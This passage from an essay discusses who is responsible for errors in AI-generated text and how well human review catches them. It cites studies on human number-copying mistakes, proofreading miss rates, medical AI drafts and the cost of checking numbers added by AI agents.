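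Organisations can be responsible too. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

These rules assume that the responsible person can find the errors. There is a reasonable case for this, because institutions have always had to deal with people who get numbers wrong. *Reading numbers is hard, and the difficulty is a syntactic one* describes an experiment in which 79 adults wrote down numbers they heard and got 4.6% wrong on average. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* examined 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and found that 79 concerned numbers and 121 concerned words. Dictation is harder than copying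 from a page, and corrections include only the errors someone noticed, so neither figure gives a human error rate for ordinary copying.

Human review also helps. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one that described procedures nobody had performed. Five of the six doctors who used that draft removed the false statement, but the least experienced doctor left it in.

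AI drafts aren't necessarily less accurate than human ones. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. None of these medical comparisons reports numerical errors separately.

This is good evidence that review is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that it is sufficient. Participants in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* missed 39% of planted errors in spelling, grammar and meaning, most of which they could have found without a source. Reviewers of numbers also often look for typical human slips. *Transcribing historical Canadian weather data* lists typing 1.01 for 10.1, and writing 57 for 51 because the bar on a handwritten 5 makes the 1 look like a 7. Quality-control staff on that project compare the typed table with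 an image of the original, which would work equally well for a model's output. But a reviewer who looked only for odd digits or misplaced decimals would miss a genuine value from the wrong row.

The amount of material to check is also a problem. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and checking numbers could become another. When reviewers asked for new analyses, the unchecked agents in Nguyen and Bagci's experiment added about 31 numbers to each paper. At 45.8 seconds per number, one person could check the additions to about 18 papers in a seven-hour day, so an organisation whose agents revised 100 papers a day would need five or six full-time checkers.
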